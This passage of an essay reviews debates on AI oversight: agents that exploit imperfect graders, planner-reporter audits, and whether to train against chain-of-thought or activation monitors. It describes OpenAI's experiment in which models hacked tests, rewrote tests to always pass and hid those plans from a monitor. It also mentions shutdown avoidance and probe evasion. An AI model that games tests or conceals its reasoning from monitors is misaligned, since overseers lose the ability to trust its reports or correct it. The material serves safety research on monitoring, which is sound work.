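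Developers could prevent this by letting the reward update only the planner's own layers, much as Byrnes's design lets reward update desires but not beliefs. But the reporter would no longer have access to any reasoning in those layers, so developers have to accept one weakness or the other.

### Turner's argument against optimizing a grader

Some researchers think developers should not build planners of this kind at all. In *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* (2022), Alex Turner and Garrett Baker consider an AI system with an actor, which proposes plans, and a grader, which is meant to score them by how many diamonds they would produce. Suppose training works as intended, and the actor's only goal is to find the plan with the highest score. Producing diamonds is then just a means to a high score, and a plan that fools the grader serves the goal equally well. As the actor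 becomes more capable, it finds more ways to fool the grader.

Turner and Baker illustrate this with two imaginary children. One wants to do whatever his mother would rate as working hard, and the other wants to work hard. At first they behave alike. Then the first child learns that his mother has a crush on his gym teacher and overrates plans that involve being near the teacher, so he spends more time near the teacher and less on his work. When he is much cleverer, he discovers that some meaningless scribbles on a blackboard make his model of his mother give a rating of ten million instead of the usual eight or nine. The other child may sometimes misjudge what counts as hard work, but he has no reason to look for such errors.

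The argument is about what a trained agent is trying to achieve. It doesn't rule out using a grader to give rewards during training, since rewards could teach an agent to care about diamonds without making it care about the grader's score. The argument also applies even if the agent doesn't tamper with any equipment, because the grader can be a calculation inside the agent.

Turner argues that the problem is as severe for a simple goal, such as planting flowers, as for the full range of human values, which suggests that it comes from the design rather than the goal. He personally estimates about a 95% chance that no one will train a grader that is secure against an actor of similar intelligence, and about a 90% chance that no one will even if the grader is somewhat smarter. Many proposals assume that judging a plan is easier than devising one, but Turner thinks this assumption fails when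 someone has designed the plan to mislead the judge.

In a later essay, *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, Turner argues that robust grading is unnecessary as well as extremely hard. In his alternative, developers reward an agent for collecting diamonds until it comes to value diamonds. These values then influence which plans it considers. An agent that can reason about its own thinking would predict that looking for ways to fool itself leads to fewer diamonds, so it would not look for them.

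On this view, the agent's values don't have to be exact. A student who cares slightly more about grades and one who cares slightly more about learning will probably both do well at school. A grader has to be much more accurate if a powerful search examines every possible plan, because a single large error can determine which plan is chosen. Turner accepts that a grader would be safe if it gave full marks only to a few plans listed in advance. But such a grader wouldn't help find plans that people couldn't have devised themselves.

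### What critics reply

Critics object that Turner's alternative moves the difficulty to an earlier stage, where developers have to give the agent the right values. Suppose they reward it for producing pictures of diamonds, mistaking them for real ones. The agent may learn to value pictures, and will then pursue them with all its ability. Or it may learn to value pretty, transparent rocks, and later fill the world with quartz. Errors in an agent's values could therefore be as harmful as errors in a grader. An imperfect grader can also be good enough if the agent can't find its mistakes.

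One defender of Turner's view answered that faulty training threatens both designs, since developers who want a grader-optimizing agent could also end up with the wrong grader or the wrong actor. But the defender argued that only the grader-optimizing agent wants to fool the grader even when training has succeeded. The critic replied that if everything had gone to plan, the grader would be too good to fool.

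The vault numbers support Turner's argument if the planner searches every plan, since one mistake in a million can determine the choice. Such mistakes matter less for an agent that thinks of three plans and picks the best. But critics point out that considering only three plans isn't safe in itself, because the process that generates them may already favour bad ones.

Another objection is that an agent with its own values can also put pressure on those values. Suppose an AI that values diamonds could make its factories 0.001% more efficient by allowing some impurities. It has to decide how impure a stone can be and still count as a diamond, and it has a reason to choose a loose standard because it wants efficiency. Turner's defender expects the agent to be careful, because it wants to avoid filling the universe with things it doesn't currently consider diamonds. The critic thinks an agent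 that optimizes a grader could have similar reasons to avoid errors, depending on how it reasons about its goal.

Using a grader also lets developers leave some goals undecided at first. An evaluator who is unsure whether diamonds or sapphires are better can give high scores to plans that leave time to decide, whereas developers have to choose diamonds before they can reward an agent for collecting them.

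Developers may also be unwilling to give up powerful search. In the discussion of *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*, a commenter argued that AI systems will need to get the benefits of planning without the dangers. Turner answered that he opposes only designs that require a grader to withstand a search over an exponentially large number of plans, not planning itself. Christiano and colleagues worry that searching for plans people can't follow may be very effective, and that someone may then build such systems despite the risk.

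The exchange relies on thought experiments, and Turner says his account of how the second child thinks is speculative. His alternative would still require monitors, because developers would need some way to find out which values an agent had learned.

### Limiting the search

Developers who keep a planner and a reporter can weaken the search by having the planner choose at random among good plans. Suppose the reporter approves 1,090 plans, including 100 unsafe ones that all look better than every safe plan. If the planner picks at random from the best-looking tenth, 100 of those 109 plans are unsafe, so the risk is 92%. Picking from all 1,090 reduces the risk to 9%, but loses most of the benefit of preferring better plans.

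Choosing a plan at random is therefore safe only if unsafe plans are a small share of the pool. Turner doubts that they are when plans are long and complicated, because there may be many more ways to get a top score by building an AI that persuades the grader than by doing the task. If so, a random choice among the top-scoring plans would probably be a bad one.

Christiano and colleagues rely on bad outcomes being rare to address manipulation that people wouldn't recognize even with a truthful reporter. In their example, a person watches a ten-second advertisement by a brilliant marketer who wants more paperclips. Five years later, they decide to spend their time making paperclips, and nothing in their reasoning looks wrong. But beforehand, they would have been equally willing to watch many other advertisements, and after almost any of those they would have considered the paperclip future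 bad. An AI could therefore give more weight to the view they would hold in most of the futures that looked equally good beforehand.

This assumes that manipulation is rare unless someone selects for it, and that the AI can predict futures that never happen. The typical outcome can also be the wrong one to follow. If people would slowly go mad in most possible atmospheres, the AI should favour the unusual one in which they stay sane. Christiano and colleagues would therefore let the AI depart from the typical view to keep people in conditions like those they are adapted to.

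A planner that seeks approval from people in the future it creates can also get it by making those people easy to please. Christiano and colleagues propose having people in one possible future judge a different one, so that the planner gains nothing by changing the people who live with its plan.

### Training the reporter on its mistakes

Developers can also use adversarial training, in which they search for plans that the reporter wrongly approves, label them and retrain the reporter on them. Suppose this removes 99 of the 100 mistakes without adding new ones. A random choice among approved plans is then safe 99.9% of the time, and a search of 10,000 random plans has only a 1% chance of including the remaining mistake. A search of all million plans still chooses that mistake if it has the best footage. Retraining therefore works much better with a limited search than on its own.

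It also assumes that someone can recognize the mistakes, which people can't do if a thief leaves a perfect fake. Christiano and colleagues suggest training an AI critic to point out how a label might be wrong, and leaving out cases where its criticism makes people unsure. The remaining labels should be more accurate, but the reporter gets no examples of the deceptions that people find hardest to judge.

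### Using the reporter as a veto or an audit

In the vault example, the reporter already acts as a veto, since the planner searches for the best footage and the reporter only rejects plans. How well a veto works depends on what happens after a rejection. Suppose the 10,000 plans with convincing fake footage all look better than any safe plan, and the reporter's mistakes are spread evenly among the unsafe plans. The planner submits its best-looking plan, which is unsafe, and the reporter wrongly approves it with probability 1 in 10,000. That is the total risk if the process stops after a rejection.

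If the planner instead keeps submitting its next-best plan until one passes, it may go through all 10,000 unsafe plans before it reaches a safe one. The chance that at least one of them passes is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. The reporter is equally accurate in both cases, but repeated submissions make the planner more likely to find one of the reporter's mistakes.

An audit avoids this by stopping after the first rejection so that people can investigate. In this example, the developer will almost always be left without a usable plan and will have to improve the planner in some other way. If they keep adjusting the planner until its plans pass, they are optimizing against the audit too. An audit therefore depends on developers being able to stop, and to find and fix the cause of a rejection.

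*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), published by the research organization FAR AI, supports keeping the two roles separate. It argues that an AI system is more likely to exploit a helper model if the helper supplies its training signal than if the system's goal is largely independent of the helper's output, for example when the helper only checks whether the system has developed goals of its own.

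The article adds that exploitation is more likely if the main system understands its situation, and that it also depends on how much computing power the system has to find a flaw. A planner that knows it must pass an upcoming audit to carry out its plan has a reason to look for the reporter's mistakes, even if the developer never rewards it for passing.

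## Should developers avoid training on interpretability signals?

Developers learn the most from an audit when training has never rewarded the model for passing it. Many AI safety researchers therefore want to keep interpretability signals (information about how a model arrives at its outputs) out of training. Others think a general ban would rule out useful methods before anyone has tested them properly. Much of the disagreement is about an OpenAI experiment on chains of thought and how far its result applies to activations.

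### Where the norm comes from

Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin* that when developers optimize against a detector of unaligned thoughts, they get partly more aligned thoughts and partly unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect. He summarized this as "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026), an essay that reviews the debate, quotes the passage as a statement of the main danger.

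Yudkowsky says that training against a detector partly removes deception and partly hides it, but he doesn't say which effect is larger. His description would fit training that removes 95 of a model's 100 deceptive answers and hides the other 5 from the detector, or training that removes 5 and hides 95. A developer deciding whether to train on the detector needs to know this ratio, and only experiments can measure it.

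In March 2025, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI published *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They describe their results as the first experimental demonstration that models learn to hide their intentions in this way, though they studied chains of thought rather than activations.

### What happened when OpenAI penalized bad thoughts

Baker and colleagues first used a monitor only to observe. GPT-4o, a weaker model, read the work of an advanced reasoning model as the latter trained on programming tasks. The reasoning model had found two hacks that worked in nearly every task. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other made the test system skip its checks. The monitor caught 60% of these hacks when it saw only the model's actions and final outputs, and 95% when it also read the chain of thought, because the model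 often wrote down its plans.

The researchers then trained a less advanced model on similar tasks, rewarding it for passing the tests without triggering the monitor, which read only the chain of thought. The model could edit the tests, although the researchers had instructed it not to. They counted a solution as a hack if it passed the edited tests but failed the original ones.

Without the penalty, the model hacked openly, and more often as training went on. By the middle of training, the monitor caught almost every hack. With the penalty, the model hacked less and solved more problems honestly, but it still hacked at a significant rate, and the monitor caught almost none of those hacks. In one example, the model discussed several ways to fix the code, wrote that it wanted to double-check some functions, and then rewrote a test to always pass.

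A model can hack less and still produce more undetected hacks. Suppose a penalty cuts hacking from 60% of responses to 30% but also cuts the monitor's true positive rate from 95% to 2%. In 100 responses, total hacks fall from 60 to 30, while undetected hacks rise from 3 to about 29.

Baker and colleagues also tried using the monitor only to select among finished responses. The model wrote up to 32 solutions to each problem, and the system kept the first one the monitor accepted. Early in training, the penalized model yielded more honest solutions than the ordinary one without yielding more hacks. About a quarter of the way through, the penalized model's hacks began to get past the monitor much more often, while the ordinary model's rate stayed low. Halfway through training, however, the ordinary model often couldn't produce an acceptable solution in 32 attempts, because it hacked so often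 and wrote that it was doing so.

A developer who knew when the penalized model started hiding its hacks could stop training just before that point and keep the benefits. Baker and colleagues could see the change because they had built tasks in which a program could recognize hacks. Developers usually have no such program, so the researchers recommend against applying strong optimization pressure directly to the chains of thought of frontier reasoning models. They accept that a developer might have to release a slightly less capable model, or one that is more expensive to run, to keep its reasoning readable, and they call this a monitorability tax.

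Hiding was fairly easy in the experiment because the monitor couldn't see the model's actions and changing a test takes little thought. A more complicated hack may be hard to carry out unless the model works through the steps in writing. Baker and colleagues expect this protection to weaken as models learn to do more without a readable chain of thought.

### From a recommendation to a prohibition

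In the same month, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, turned the recommendation into a general rule in *The Most Forbidden Technique*. He uses X for a model's output, M for the method that produces it, and T for the technique used to analyse M. Under his rule, developers may train on X but never on M or T. He argues that developers rely on T to find out when a model is misbehaving, so training on it would make T fail where they need it most.

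OpenAI recommends against strong, direct pressure on chains of thought until researchers understand the effects better. Mowshowitz's rule covers every interpretability technique and has no exception for weak pressure. He also worries about indirect pressure, which he thinks arises whenever information from a monitor influences any language model's training.

By that standard, OpenAI was already applying some pressure. Its researchers used the monitor to find flawed tasks, then fixed them. Since they fixed only the flaws that the monitor revealed, training could gradually favour hacks that the model didn't mention. Baker and colleagues acknowledged this risk but had found no evidence of it.

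Closing a loophole in a training task should put much less pressure on the model to hide what it is doing than penalizing the response that used it, because exploiting a closed loophole earns no reward whether or not the model mentions it. The remaining danger comes from loopholes that the model hardly ever mentions, because the monitor doesn't flag them for anyone to fix.

Ordinary commercial decisions can also put indirect pressure on the chain of thought. Long chains of thought are expensive, so a developer may penalize length, which could push more of the reasoning into the activations. Users like to see the reasoning, but a company that shows it has to make it follow the company's content rules. Baker and colleagues suggest showing users a summary written by a second model, so that the original can stay unrestricted. But if users rate answers partly based on the summaries, training on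 those ratings still puts some pressure on the original chain of thought.

Mowshowitz thinks the monitorability tax is worth accepting even for selfish reasons. He would rather have one employee he could count on than three he had to watch for cheating. But he points out that a safe model also benefits people other than its developer, so companies will tend to spend too little on safety.

Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, agreed that developers should probably not optimize against chains of thought, but warned against treating this as a complete solution. A sufficiently capable deceptive model could leave its plans out of its chain of thought even if no one had ever penalized it for writing them down.

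### What does this imply for activations?

OpenAI used GPT-4o's verdict only to set the reward, but the model being trained still learned to evade detection. The LeetCode experiments later showed that a probe used in the same way can also fail.

However, the penalty acts more directly on a chain of thought than it would on activations. When the monitor flags a sentence that reveals a hack, policy-gradient training makes that sentence less likely. The training changes the activations that produce a given text only as a side effect.

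A model can also leave its plan out of the chain of thought more easily than out of its activations. If it can carry out a simple hack without writing about it, removing the revealing sentence doesn't make the hack less effective. But the activations must still contain whatever leads the model to hack, because it uses them to compute its next action.

To describe this difference, Baker and colleagues call a chain of thought or a set of activations faithful, with respect to some behaviour, if it contains all the information needed to predict that behaviour. They call it legible to a monitor if that monitor can extract the information. A chain of thought with no mention of the behaviour may not be faithful, in which case no monitor can predict the behaviour from it. The full set of activations should remain faithful, so when a probe fails, the activations are not legible to that probe, but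 a different monitor might still work.

This is a reason to expect activations to be the more robust source, but it doesn't guarantee that developers can find the right monitor. If every monitor they try fails, they can't tell whether the information is missing or just hard to read. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* similarly argues that probes are preferable to chain-of-thought monitors as training signals, because developers can hold back probes at other layers or fit new ones, and because a probe penalty takes less away from human auditors, who could never read activations directly anyway.

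But a probe penalty also changes what the model writes, including its chain of thought, so a developer who trains on activations could damage both sources of evidence. Baker and colleagues name activation monitoring as one of the few methods left if models learn to write chains of thought that completely hide their intentions. Supporters of Mowshowitz's rule can reasonably reply that activation monitoring is worth protecting because so few alternatives would remain.

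### Training on outputs can obscure the reasoning too

Mowshowitz's rule permits training on outputs, but Baker and colleagues suspected that this could also make a model's reasoning less informative, because the same weights produce the chain of thought and the answer. A model that learns not to mention something in its answers might stop mentioning it in its reasoning too. Later experiments found that training on outputs alone can obscure the chain of thought, an effect researchers call feedback spillover.

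The reward can also reach the reasoning without any carry-over of habits. If c is the chain of thought, y is the answer and the reward R depends only on y, the policy gradient is

∇J = E[R(y) (∇log π(c) + ∇log π(y|c))].

The reward multiplies both terms, so training reinforces any chain of thought that tends to lead to a highly rewarded answer. Suppose half of a model's chains of thought state a plan to hack. A monitor that reads only the answers passes 20% of those that follow a stated plan and 60% of the others. If passing answers earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the average reward is 0.4. Chains of thought that state a plan then have an average advantage of −0.2, and the others have +0.2. Training will make stated plans rarer even though the monitor has no access to the chains of thought.

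Training against chains of thought that state a plan to hack may make a model more honest, if the chains without a stated plan usually lead to honest solutions. But if those chains lead to hacks that look better in the answer, the training favours concealment.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, has proposed using one model to reason and another to write the answer. Developers would train only the second model to make answers look good, which should keep that pressure off the reasoning. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, has objected to the proposal, and Mowshowitz broadly agrees with his objections.

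Because of spillover, leaving a monitor out of the reward may not be enough to preserve it. This also applies to monitors that read activations, since Duan found that routine fine-tuning damaged about half of the probes tested. Developers need to test held-out monitors regularly, whatever they train on.

### The dispute over Goodfire

The argument became more practical in February 2026, when Goodfire, the company behind the hallucination probes, published its plans in *Intentionally designing the future of AI*. Cofounder Thomas McGrath argues that developers currently train a model, test it, adjust the data and try again, knowing little about what each example teaches the model. Goodfire wants to use interpretability tools to see what a model is about to learn from an example, then choose which parts of that it should learn.

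His illustration is a text that solves mathematical problems in the voice of a pirate. Ordinary training on many such texts would make a model better at mathematics and also teach it to talk like a pirate. Goodfire used a sparse autoencoder to split the training update into labelled features. For each feature, it calculated

attribution = average over tokens of z · (d · g),

where z is the feature's activation, d is its vector and g is the gradient at that token. If a feature has an activation of 2 and the gradient's component along its vector is 0.3, the token contributes 0.6. A large attribution, positive or negative, indicates that the update strongly affects the feature. Besides mathematics and pirate speech, the update affected features for encouraging language and for transitional phrases that begin with "So".

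McGrath says that deleting the pirate directions from the gradient fails because the data still reward pirate speech, so the model finds another way to represent it. He says that some algorithms can select what a model learns without the model getting around them like this, an approach he calls "not fighting backprop". The essay doesn't explain how Goodfire's own algorithm does this for the pirate text, but it cites preventative steering, concept ablation and gradient routing among the company's inspirations.

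One critic objected that selecting parts of an update would solve the problem only if developers knew every part and interpreted it correctly. Otherwise, the critic argued, the optimization pressure would move into the parts they didn't understand. This is a serious problem for methods that rely on SAEs, because SAE labels can be wrong and SAE features leave out some of the information in the activations.

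McGrath accepts that simple ways of training against a probe often teach the model to fool it. He cites Goodfire's hallucination results, where a frozen copy of the model supplied the reward, as evidence that modest changes to the method can prevent this. He also accepts that using interpretability in training may compromise it as an independent test. He suggests that developers use tools that need little compute, such as SAEs, during training and reserve slower, more thorough ones for a final examination. The slower tools could include activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, and AI agents that do interpretability research.

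The division is efficient because a training tool has to run constantly and a final examination happens only once. It works as a safeguard only if the two kinds of tool fail in different ways. McGrath concedes that many interpretability tools share assumptions about how networks represent concepts, which limits how independent of each other they can be. He calls all such solutions hypothetical and says developers would have to test them extensively before using them on a frontier model.

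Critics were also concerned about Goodfire's incentives. A commenter on Neel Nanda's essay *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* doubted that investors could expect more than $1.2 billion in future profits unless Goodfire helped to train frontier models. Nanda replied that helping to train frontier models would be a poor business plan. There are only about five potential customers, and they could develop the methods themselves, so he didn't expect any of them to pay more than about $25 million. He thought companies that adapt open models were a more likely market.

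### Are internals the last independent test?

The main argument for restraint is that training on a model's activations leaves developers no earlier stage of its processing to check. One of Nanda's commenters describes the available checks as a series of steps back towards the causes of behaviour. A developer who trains on behaviour can look for hidden problems in the chain of thought, and one who suspects the chain of thought can look at the activations. If the developer trains on the activations and the bad behaviour disappears, the model may have improved, or its activations may have become as misleading as its answers.

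The same commenter expects developers to adopt a useful technique unless someone has already shown that it causes concealment. The commenter says that Anthropic originally trained on chains of thought, and that it took a paper from OpenAI to make the case against doing so. Developers would be just as tempted by a probe reward that seemed to stop reward hacking. The commenter thinks they should have to show that a method is safe before they use it.

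Nanda replies that other researchers could easily test whether a method causes concealment, and that he would probably assign the project to a trainee. But he thinks that, besides a broken probe, critics would need evidence either that the training had failed to improve the model's behaviour or that the probe had been important for auditing. This case was easier to make for chains of thought, which people can read and already use.

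Independent research would help only if it came before training on interpretability signals became widespread and resembled the conditions at large companies. The existing experiments with probe rewards used small models and short training runs. Such experiments could reveal evasion, but finding none would be only weak evidence that a frontier model wouldn't learn it.

### Is every training target a proxy?

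Nanda argues for research into training on interpretability signals. He points out that developers can never train directly on what they want, so they reward outputs that look good to a person or another model, which is an imperfect measure. He sees no fundamental reason to allow rewards based on behaviour but forbid those based on internals. Using internals might even make some goals easier to specify, such as a model doing the right thing for the right reason, or behaving well without first recognizing that it is being tested.

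Wentworth accepts the comparison but draws the opposite conclusion. According to *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, he thinks developers shouldn't train against detectors of bad outputs either, because this rewards bad behaviour that looks good and makes the remaining problems harder to find. The essay disagrees, noting that companies already train models with other models' ratings of their answers, and that the resulting models are mostly helpful and honest. But it also acknowledges that current models oversell incomplete work and play down problems. One would expect these failures from training that rewards answers for looking good, so the evidence supports both sides to some extent.

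The commenter who described the series of steps replied that Nanda's comparison misses the point. The objection to training on internals is that developers need something they haven't trained on to check the result, and this holds even if internals are as good a proxy as behaviour.

Nanda answers that there are many ways to monitor a model's internals. If linear probes stop working, nonlinear ones may still work. If all probes fail, activation oracles might not, and a model that hides one concept may leave others readable. On this view, training against one tool makes that tool and perhaps some similar ones unreliable, but not interpretability as a whole. He doesn't claim to know that the other tools would still work, and he gives this uncertainty as a reason to do the research.

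He also questions how much developers would lose if this training damaged interpretability tools. When he wrote the essay in early 2026, he didn't trust any existing lie detector, and he considered the use of interpretability in Anthropic's published safety assessments experimental. He thought internals had proved important so far only for detecting misuse. This argument is weaker now that OpenAI uses activation probes to monitor its own models, because a method that damaged those probes would immediately make that monitoring less reliable.

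Nanda thinks the purpose of training matters too. He expects little harm to audits if a developer uses internals to improve a model's coding style or help it adapt to a user's culture. Training against reward hacking is more worrying, because it could affect how the model represents deception in general. The uses most relevant to safety may therefore also be the most likely to damage safety monitors.

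### Keeping one measure untouched

Kokotajlo takes a position between a ban and unrestricted use. He agrees that there is no strong principled reason to train on behaviour but not on the chain of thought, since behaviour in training is a proxy for behaviour when the stakes are high. But he insists that developers keep some test of what the model is really thinking, and that they not train on that test or on "anything remotely similar to it". He considers the chain of thought the best candidate for this test.

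How restrictive this rule is depends on what counts as similar. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* distinguishes two ways measures can be related. They may miss the same misbehaviour from the start, or they may get worse together when a developer trains against one. A developer can check for shared blind spots before training, but has to train against one measure to find out whether they get worse together. In OpenAI's experiment, a second chain-of-thought monitor would have been a poor held-out test, because the revealing sentences had disappeared from the chain of thought that both monitors would read.

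The review would reserve the label "most forbidden technique" for training that ignores such precautions. According to the review, the risk is lower when gradients don't pass through the probe, when the model can easily find an honest way to earn the reward, and when the detector and KL penalties are strong enough to favour honesty. It also recommends keeping measures unrelated to the training signal available for validation. Goodfire's hallucination training fits this description fairly well.

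Another proposal is that developers should train against a monitor only if they can explain why disguising the features it reads would be much harder for the model than giving up the misbehaviour. Suppose a model avoids being shut down because staying on helps it achieve almost any goal. Training against a linear probe on SAE features would then be a poor choice, because evading the probe is easy compared with giving up shutdown avoidance. A habit that contributes little to the model's reward would be a better target. The commentator who proposed this test expects that people who train on probes can almost never give such an explanation, but thinks critics should ask for one before objecting.

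Kokotajlo's rule and the sturdiness test address different failures. A developer might have a good argument that a probe is hard to evade and still be wrong, and a measure kept out of training could reveal the mistake. It can't make a weak training signal work, but it can keep the developer from releasing the resulting model.

Developers also have to choose which measure to keep out of training and use for audits. Some commentators would reverse Kokotajlo's preference, training on chains of thought if necessary and reserving probes. The choice is harder than it was in 2025 because models such as GPT-6 Astra reveal less in their reasoning. Even a chain of thought that no one has trained on may therefore be a weak final test. Keeping both measures out of training would be safer, but developers could then train only on the model's outputs.

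### What have developers promised?

Several safety researchers, including Jeffrey Ladish, welcomed OpenAI's 2025 recommendation. Ladish added that Anthropic had said it followed the same policy. Kokotajlo, quoted by Mowshowitz, predicted that the policy would come under pressure. If researchers found that models performed better when they reasoned in forms people can't read, he wrote, companies would have to abandon readable reasoning, fall behind their competitors or agree on a common rule. He thought most would abandon readable reasoning.

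Companies can also break such a policy by accident. Anthropic and OpenAI have both done so by exposing chains of thought to the graders that determine rewards during training. In September 2026, OpenAI stated that its automated graders do not see chains of thought. This rules out the kind of penalty that Baker and colleagues tested, but training on outputs could still affect chains of thought. It also doesn't cover the earlier stage in which models learn to imitate written examples of reasoning, which Baker and colleagues list as another possible source of less readable chains of thought.

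These policies concern text, so a company could follow them and still reward a model for its probe scores. Anthropic has said that it doesn't train against its reward-hacking monitor, but that statement covers only one monitor, not activations in general. McGrath has promised on Goodfire's behalf not to endorse training on interpretability signals in a risky setting, such as a frontier training run, unless researchers have found a strong solution to the problem of keeping an independent test. When critics asked him to rule out the leading AI companies as customers, he declined, saying that Goodfire might want to sell them monitoring tools or a training method that had met this standard.

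Nanda expects practical obstacles to delay any use of interpretability signals in training. Frontier companies have highly optimized training systems, and he thinks they would take the trouble to add model internals only for a major gain. Other people in the discussion disagreed. One estimated that the changes would take a few days at most, and another suggested reading the activations after each response and adding the probe's score to the reward. Nanda agreed that this version would be easier, but said it would still take a lot of compute because the model would have to process every response a second time.

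One commenter also pointed out that developers have already trained against reward models, which work much like probes, without obvious harm to interpretability. But reward models usually score general quality using the activations of a separate network, so this experience is weak evidence of what would happen if developers rewarded a model for showing no sign of deception in its own activations.
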